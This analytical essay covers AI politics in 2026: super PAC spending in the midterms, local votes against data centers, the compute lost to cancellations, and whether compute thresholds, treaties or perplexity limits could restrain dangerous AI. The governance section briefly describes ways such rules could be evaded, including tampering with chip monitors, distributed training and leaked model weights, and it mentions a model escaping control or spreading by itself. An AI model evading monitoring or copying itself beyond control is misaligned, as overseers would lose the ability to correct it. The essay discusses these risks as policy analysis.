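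Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model, so its near-perfect record in the primaries should be read with the same caution. Kovacevich says AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win.

White's lists make it possible to identify the AI money in the competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election. The table includes the groups' primary spending on the same candidates.

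| Race | AI group's spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, up to $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Democrat |
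| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Republican |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Democrat |

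Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Guardrails Alliance favors stronger regulation.

The candidates' parties predict these results better than the groups' views on AI do. Democrats won every race except Nebraska's, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Public First wants more regulation, but its candidate in Alabama lost, as did the candidates of groups that want less. The Republican it opposed in Colorado lost.

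### What the results can show

AI groups that mainly supported Republicans in close races would probably have done badly even if AI had not been an issue, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere. NBC projected that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Rich donors with no particular interest in AI regulation also lost. Elon Musk, the largest donor of the midterms, supported the losing candidate in the Texas Senate race, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*).

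The losses don't show that the money was useless either, because groups often spend most when their candidate is in trouble. The main super PAC for Senate Republicans planned to put $5 million into South Carolina as an "insurance policy" when that race looked uncertain. In the 1970s the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that members of Congress who spent more on reelection tended to do worse, because they spent more when they faced strong challengers. A simple comparison of spending and results can therefore make effective advertising look harmful.

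Experiments avoid this problem, and they suggest that advertising matters more in primaries. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average persuasive effect of about zero in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. If advertising does matter more in primaries, AI groups were right to spend most of their money in the spring, and the November results show little about what they achieved.

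Some winners campaigned on AI. Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan called for a ban on superintelligence and a new agency to police AI companies. Rutinel, who won in Colorado, had sponsored a broad state AI bill. Their victories are good evidence that a candidate can take such positions and still win a competitive race, but much weaker evidence that the positions won votes, since Democrats who said less about AI won similar races on the same night.

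Where AI did move voters, fear of catastrophe was probably not the main reason. El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats, and voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. Before the September warnings, Blue Rose Research found that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 issues.

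A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who ignored it, measuring how far each group ran ahead of the party's usual vote. The test would still be imperfect, because candidates choose to talk about AI where they expect it to help. Researchers would also need to separate promises about electricity bills from promises about superintelligence, since a voter who wants cheaper power may not care who controls the most capable models.

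The money may have more effect on Congress than it had on voters. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, and that its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, says it has $50 million to campaign for data centers. Members of Congress who saw what happened to Bores may worry about a primary challenge in 2028, even if they also saw Darline Graham lose.

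## Local opposition to data centers

A vote on a data center is mostly about one issue, unlike a congressional race, so local disputes are the most direct evidence that public opposition can deny AI developers something they need. Opponents have stopped far more American projects since 2025 than in earlier years, although construction has also reached a record high.

### Why frontier models need large data centers

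Companies use data centers to train large models and to run them for customers, as Techstrong IT notes. Training is harder in small buildings. A good AI chip from 2023 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's frontier safety law begins to apply. A company with 100,000 such chips could finish in about a month. The chips work on a single calculation and constantly exchange results, so companies usually put them close together. With cooling, they would draw very roughly 150 megawatts, as much power as over 100,000 American homes use.

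In November 2026, voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A data center at that limit could run about 17,000 of these chips, which would need about six months for the same training run. Running a finished model is easier to spread across many small sites, because each request needs only a few chips.

### How opponents stop a project

A developer usually needs land that the local government has zoned for a data center. Officials can refuse to rezone a site, or they can use zoning to ban data centers throughout their jurisdiction. In June 2026, San Marcos became the first Texas city to adopt such a ban, over fears about water and energy (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). The developer may also need environmental permits, such as those for backup generators.

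Data centers also need to connect to the power grid, and state commissions regulate many of the utilities that connect them. In Georgia, electricity bills became a major issue in elections for the commission, and in November Democrats won control of it for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

Residents can sue over a data center's rezoning or environmental review, and even a weak case may delay the project. They can also press for a temporary halt to approvals (a moratorium) while officials write rules, or collect signatures for a referendum. They may also vote out officials who ignore them. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port authority officials in a dispute over a data center, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025).

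Opponents often combine several of these methods. In North Carolina, a developer withdrew a 250-megawatt project after protests and zoning changes. One resident, Lorraine McAvoy, complained that the cost of new infrastructure "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," Fortune (2026) reported.

A local vote against a data center does not always stop it. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began there weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). The developer had sued, and the township settled rather than fight a much richer opponent in court.

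### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, gives the most detailed breakdown in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

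| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers completely | 5 |
| Banned large ones only, or allowed narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Added zoning rules, required public votes or demanded financial guarantees | 5 |
| Refused a rezoning or another step toward a project | 6 |
| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood) | 1 |

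Some reports overstate the results. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, write that more than 40 restrictions passed, including at least 17 total bans. Bonatesta counts 27 measures that passed, including 17 bans, of which 12 were partial. In most of the industry's other 13 defeats, voters rejected measures that favored it, and more than half of those measures were advisory.

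Still, 77 percent of voters in these contests opposed data center development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). That figure overstates national opposition, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which people organize where they are already angry. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But opposition in Ohio was widespread. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

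Courts will decide whether some of these votes can stop projects already under way. About 80 percent of Trenton's voters approved the 25-megawatt limit, but the real estate company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center there with the city's permission. Prologis sued nine days after the vote, arguing that Ohio law protects developers who have received valid permits and spent heavily because of them (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). If Prologis wins, similar bans elsewhere in Ohio may stop only projects that have not started.

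### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, keeps the best-known tally, which includes both delayed and canceled projects. The news site Heatmap and the climate company Relae (formerly Carbon Direct) count only projects that developers or governments ended.

| Compiler | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
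| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | Not given | Canceled |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The first row is from Fortune, the second from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the third from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap counted 2 cancellations in 2023 and 6 in 2024 before its count reached 25, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026).

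Opposition was probably not fading in 2026, even though Data Center Watch's total fell by nearly half between the first and second quarters. A few very large projects can change a quarter's total, and cancellations kept rising. Relae counted 16 in the third quarter, up from 7 a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

Delayed projects make up much of the larger totals. In its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch classified $18 billion as blocked and the other $46 billion, or 72 percent, as delayed.

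Data Center Watch compiles its reports with large language models and human analysts. Exponent notes that the first report did not attribute every cancellation or suspension to activists, because permitting problems and regulatory changes also delayed projects. 10a Labs sells some of its reports to people who want to know about political risk, so it benefits if that risk seems important, although it describes its research as objective and nonpartisan.

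Relae's figures give better evidence of cause because they separate projects by how they ended. Of the 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Researchers can check a denial in the public record, but a company that withdraws may blame local opposition when it has also lost a customer or failed to find enough electricity.

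### Statewide limits and the federal response

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. The state will pause environmental permits for the largest new data centers for up to a year while it writes rules, according to her press release (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). The legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted by order instead (Hughes 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the affected projects at $10 billion.

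Other states may also pause or restrict data center development. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania restricted data centers by executive order in August after his proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses. Liu and colleagues count at least nine newly elected Democratic governors who campaigned on a pause or new restrictions.

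President Trump demanded that New York immediately reverse its pause on data centers, and Hochul refused within hours (Stan 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Trump has also said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). But such statements do not override zoning decisions, and his administration has mostly used methods that leave local powers intact.

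In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up their own permits for data centers (White House, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). A year later he promoted a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, meant to keep households from paying for data centers' power. He was expected to announce that 23 governors had signed it (Rowe, *WATCH LIVE*, 2026). In December 2026 he signed a law that sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews, gives developers more protection from lawsuits, and limits states' power to challenge projects over water quality. Liu and colleagues expect the law to speed up transmission lines but do little about local refusals, because developers build the vast majority of data centers on private land and need state and local approval.

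*How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argues that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. Using them would be politically awkward, since many of the objecting towns are in Republican areas. The preemption bill that Trump requested in December 2025 was supposed to leave most state data center rules in place. State legislatures could override their own cities, as some have done to allow more housing, and a Texas state senator has promised to challenge the ban in San Marcos. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that few legislatures are likely to do this, because data centers are so unpopular.

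### How much compute the opposition costs

Electrical capacity is a better guide to a project's computing power than its value, because some budgets include expensive chips and others cover only the building. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. The following figures for American data centers are only a rough basis for comparison, because they come from an automated news summary, AllMind AI's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (2026).

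| Planned opening | Announced | Under construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 GW | about 4 GW |
| 2027 | 21.5 GW | 6.3 GW |
| No firm date | 37 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Total | 70.5 GW | about 14.8 GW |

The canceled capacity equals about 32 percent of the capacity under construction (4.7/14.8) but only 7 percent of announced capacity (4.7/70.5). The lower figure is fairer because most of the canceled projects were still plans. Even 7 percent may exaggerate the loss, since companies would never have built some of those projects anyway. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers, disputes the claim that half of the American sites due in 2026 are late or canceled. If the firm is right, more capacity is under construction than the table shows.

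Cancellations in 2026 have been larger. The Saline data center is supposed to use about 1.4 gigawatts and costs $16 billion. If that ratio were typical, the $64 billion in cancellations that Relae counted in one quarter would represent about 5.6 gigawatts, more than was canceled in all of 2025. Four such quarters would remove about 22 gigawatts, or 32 percent of the announced total.

How much time these losses represent depends on how fast compute is growing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.3 each year. If opponents permanently removed a share *s* of the industry's compute, the industry would need ln(1/(1 − *s*))/ln(3.3) years of growth at that rate to make up the loss.

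| Compute lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|
| 7% | about 3 weeks |
| 32% | about 4 months |

Delaying every new data center would reduce available compute more. If all new compute arrived six months late, the industry would have about 55 percent as much as planned at any given time (1/3.3⁰·⁵), and after a one-year delay it would have about 30 percent. No existing restriction comes close to delaying all new compute, because New York's moratorium covers only one state and companies elsewhere can install better chips in buildings they already have.

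These estimates probably overstate the effect on frontier models, because a company that is short of compute can take some from its customers or less important research and still train its best model on time. But if opponents stop the one site that a company had chosen for its next large training run, the delay could be much longer than average.

Opposition is only one cause of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate estimates up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be late. The firm found no sign of construction on up to 11 gigawatts of planned capacity, though a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Shortages of power and grid equipment cause some of the delays. As with nuclear reactors, it is difficult to say which obstacle would have been enough by itself. But some executives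 told The Information that they now worry more about community resistance than about power.

### Whether projects end or only move

The lost capacity would be smaller still if developers moved their projects elsewhere. Exponent found that several large projects in Data Center Watch's first report had faced no local opposition. The developer had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. A tally that counts the first proposal as blocked and ignores the second overstates the lost capacity.

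Total construction has not fallen. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges delays and moratoria but reports that construction starts are still rising sharply. The real estate firm CBRE reported record construction in the first half of 2026, with Atlanta overtaking Northern Virginia, long the largest market (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Opposition could have pushed some projects from Northern Virginia to Atlanta, but cheaper land or more available power could also explain the shift. Construction might have grown faster without the opposition.

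Moving a data center project to a new site takes time. Only 1.4 percent of data center space in the main American markets was vacant, so a company that loses a site can't easily rent a replacement. It has to find land, apply for power and face a new set of neighbors. Moving is also becoming harder because governments increasingly restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Although a single town's ban may only send a project to the next county, widespread bans could leave developers with few good sites.

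There is less evidence of projects moving abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a huge campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, before most of the American cancellations, so opposition at home is unlikely to have been the main reason. More companies might look abroad if several large states adopted moratoria. This could be worse for safety than moving to another state, because a foreign government would have more control over the computers and American officials would find them harder to inspect.

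Researchers could measure displacement by following each canceled project for two or three years and recording whether the developer or its intended customer added similar capacity elsewhere. Comparing towns where the vote was close would also help, but most of the November votes were probably too lopsided for that.

### What opponents object to

Few surveys ask opponents to rank their reasons, but other evidence consistently suggests that local effects matter most to them. In its first report, Data Center Watch found that the most common themes were electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time." King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, reports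 that Hochul defended her moratorium by saying that progress shouldn't bring noise pollution, less water or "a higher utility bill."

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, only 14 percent of respondents in early 2026 expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. Opposition to local data centers also grew during the year without a matching rise in pessimism about AI.

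Public statements may still understate concern about AI catastrophe. A zoning board can refuse a project because of noise or traffic, but it usually has no authority to judge whether a model might escape human control, so a resident who fears superintelligence has reason to talk about water at the hearing instead. Such residents would be hard to identify from meeting minutes, though there are probably not many of them, since few voters rank AI among their top issues.

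### Whether fewer data centers would make AI safer

Opponents' motives affect what would satisfy them. If people object to higher bills, a company can pay for its own power plant. It can also use less water, build farther from houses, and give money to the town. OpenAI has announced "community plans" for its largest campuses, and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge has a similar purpose. These measures could remove most of the opposition without changing the models the company trains. Concessions such as quieter cooling systems improve residents' lives but don't make AI less likely to cause a catastrophe.

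Canceling a data center does not make existing AI systems safer or require a company to test a model, protect it from theft or report its escape. Models would also keep improving for a while even if compute stopped growing. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

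The best argument that opposition helps is that it gives people more time, as Karpf hopes it will. If superintelligence is close, even four months could be valuable to researchers trying to learn how to control it, or to legislators about to pass a law. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it, and safety researchers need compute too. A company with less compute than it planned may cut their share before it delays its next model.

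## Whether institutional rules can stop dangerous systems from being built

A county can refuse to let a company build a data center, but it cannot control what the company trains in the data centers it already owns. Only broader rules, such as national laws and treaties, could forbid a company to build superintelligence. Whether such rules could work affects how much the political dispute matters. If nothing can stop a technology this valuable, even strong public opposition will achieve little. Politicians who dismiss the danger would also do less harm than they seem to, because the rules they block would have failed anyway.

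### The argument and its premises

The case for institutional rules has four premises:

1. Few organizations are able to build a dangerous system.
2. They need equipment that outsiders can track.
3. Inspectors can detect most violations before anyone finishes building the system.
4. Penalties or treaties make it worthwhile to comply.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centers, and a small number of factories make virtually all of the best chips. A government that tracked those factories' sales would have a good idea of who could train a frontier model.

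The fourth premise depends on the third. Suppose a company would gain $100 billion by breaking a rule if nobody noticed in time. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $100 billion for cheating to lose money on average. If they have a 90 percent chance, a penalty of about $11 billion is enough (100 × 0.1/0.9). California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter this company only if the chance of detection were above 99.999 percent. An effective rule would probably need a penalty worse than a fine, such as prison for executives or the loss of the company's chips.

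### From review boards to a draft treaty

The first two premises looked much weaker in 2015, when Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the field in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. The proposals they collected included review boards for AI research, international regulation, mass surveillance, and giving up AI altogether. They did not consider giving up AI viable, because no society had permanently given up such a general and useful technology. Nobody knew what a dangerous system would require, so inspectors would not have known what to look for, and a small group with ordinary computers might have been able to build one.

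Over the following decade, companies found that they could make models more capable by training them with more compute. This made progress expensive and gave regulators a quantity they could measure. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty as detailed as an arms control agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitors those above 10²². As Barnett explains, members would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that makes the limits easier to evade, but people could keep using existing models.

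The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored if each chip is no more powerful than Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. Sixteen of these chips would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year and need five years to reach the limit. But 100 such groups working together could reach it in under three weeks if the slow connections between them did not slow the training. Barnett therefore considers "distributed training," which spreads a training run over many small sites, one of the main threats to such a treaty.

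### How each kind of rule would work

A review board is a committee that reads a research plan before the work begins and can demand changes or reject the plan. American universities use such boards for experiments on people. A board for AI might ask whether a planned system could improve itself and how the researchers would contain it. Boards can consider details that no legislature would foresee, but they see only the plans that people bring to them. A board that a company appoints may also hesitate to stop the company's main product. The precautions that biologists agreed on at Asilomar worked largely because the biologists wanted them to.

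A license puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not train or release a model until an agency approves. Sam Altman suggested licenses for powerful models to a Senate committee in 2023. Dario Amodei now wants something similar, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Under his proposal, government or licensed private testers could block both the release of a model and training inside the company. An agency would have difficulty knowing what to approve, however. Barnett notes that standard tests often miss important abilities. An agency might never issue a license if it insisted on proof of safety, but it could approve a dangerous model if it accepted less.

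A compute threshold determines which training runs a rule covers. Developers and inspectors can both calculate a run's compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. This is a great advantage over capability tests, which can only be run once a model exists.

A conditional ban forbids something until developers meet a stated condition, as the Future of Life Institute's petition would do for superintelligence. Amodei proposes a milder version, in which companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security. A conditional ban is easier to defend than a permanent one because it ends if researchers solve the safety problem. But companies would have a strong incentive to say they had solved it, so the ban's effectiveness would depend heavily on who decides whether they have.

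A treaty can extend any of these rules to other countries. Each member must be able to check that the others comply. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Members must also be willing to punish violations, which Barnett thinks could, in extreme cases, mean using military force to disrupt a country's AI development. That threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power would be far more dangerous.

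### Thresholds that stop working

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a rule with a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. Suppose a rule covers training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train now, an equally capable one will take 10²⁶/3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the rule will not cover it.

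A threefold improvement is the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, which run up to sixtyfold a year.

| Time since the rule took effect | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if it improves sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

A single H100 can perform about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. One such chip could train the model in a year after about eight years of progress at the slower rate, or little more than two at the faster rate. It will probably take longer, because the fastest progress may not last and some improvements help only very large training runs. But if legislators took two years to agree on a threshold, it could be obsolete by the time it became law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions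 to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

A law could lower its compute threshold by a fixed factor every year, or let an agency adjust it, as the European Commission can with the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If the rule is meant to cover only the world's most capable models, the threshold has to rise instead, because companies use more compute each year. The threshold has to fall if the rule is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and the rule will then apply to more and more people. At 10²² operations, it would apply to anyone who ran one good chip for a year.

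The alternative is to slow the improvements themselves. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. That would be much more intrusive than counting chips, since it would mean telling scientists what they may study.

### Measuring the model instead of the compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Such a limit is harder than a compute limit to evade through more efficient training, because a better model gets a better score however little compute was used to train it.

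Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to agree on a first limit for their models' loss and not cross it until they have better ways to monitor AI behavior. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it by testing models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), which means it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among e⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 2.7 equally likely fragments of code. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 fragments. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

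David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that different companies' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 130. The first model's loss is 0.90 per fragment, while the second's is 0.69, so the second seems to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Companies could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test their models on the same text.

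A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI that GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan warned that if the first stage were limited, companies would do more of this later training, which "may be a more dangerous path." In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts both flaws but still wants every leading company to publish its scores, since even comparing a company's models with its own earlier ones is informative. That seems right for monitoring, but a binding limit would need independent testers and a second measure for later training.

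### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so. It identifies 15 ways this could happen and sorts them into four groups.

| What goes wrong | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of chips | Smuggling, new chip factories, tampering with monitors | Difficult, except for tampering |
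| Compute thresholds stop working | More efficient methods, distributed training | Almost impossible for better methods, difficult for distributed training |
| A dangerous model exists | A company trains it, its files leak, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Restraint becomes politically difficult | Dependence on AI, lobbying, refusal of inspections, war | Difficult for dependence and war, easier for the rest |

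Barnett's best argument for acting early concerns the third group. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a company trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, nobody could prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Inspectors would then have to watch every set of chips large enough to run it, which would be far harder than preventing its training.

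The loss of public support for restraining AI belongs to the fourth group. People may come to depend on AI at work, in medicine or for companionship, and investors are already spending heavily on the assumption that it will keep improving. A government that tried to restrain AI would then face voters who liked the technology or believed companies' promises of future cures. Barnett adds that job losses and misuse could instead increase support for restraint.

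American opinion has not moved this way so far. But frequent users of AI are less pessimistic about it than other people, so greater use might reduce support for restraint. The difference may be partly because people who already like AI probably use it more. If Barnett is right and public opposition fades, a rule that legislators pass before then may survive because laws are hard to repeal.

Opposition to data centers could also make restraint harder. Barnett wants governments to keep AI chips in a few large data centers, where they are easy to find. Towns that ban only large data centers encourage companies to use several smaller ones.

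Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. On its own, this reasoning could justify almost any restriction at almost any time. It is more persuasive for the modest steps he recommends, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, making companies report on their models' abilities, and talking to China. None of these would stop anyone from training a model, and a government that later decided the danger was imaginary would have lost little by taking them.

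### Amodei's proposal and the companies' own limits

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had started to speed up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face made him fear what a more capable swarm of agents would do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. With today's models, he writes, even "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

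His plan has three steps. First, companies would bring in outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where such agreements between competitors might violate antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

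In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law to put much of this into effect. One rule would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

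Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to Parekh, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had paused the training and evaluation of their top models in September "at a real competitive cost."

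The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then postpone disaster by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

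By the same arithmetic, the legal waiting period would postpone it by 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more that Amodei hoped for. Both figures assume that companies make no progress while they wait. Companies could continue their research with older models, so the true delay would be shorter. Anthropic could also cancel its own version of the waiting period at any time.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The companies' promises are good evidence that they consider slowing down possible, but until the accord is binding, it offers little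 protection if one of them changes its mind.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 reports emerged that the American government had asked AI companies to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, that this research was progressing unexpectedly fast. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked for the pause partly because it feared China would steal the work, and it was unclear whether all the companies complied.

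According to a summary on the news site Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA soon disputed the reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies committed to moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

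The companies did not commit to pausing cryptography research or mention any request to do so. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The NSA reportedly worried that American research could help an adversary make them sooner. Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on how well the companies protect their results.

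This case supports the premise that only a few groups matter, since officials had to talk to just two or three companies. It is weaker evidence that governments can detect dangerous work, because the companies reported it themselves. A company that expected to lose a valuable product might not have reported it. The case also provides little evidence about binding rules, since a company can refuse a request and the public can't tell whether anyone complied.

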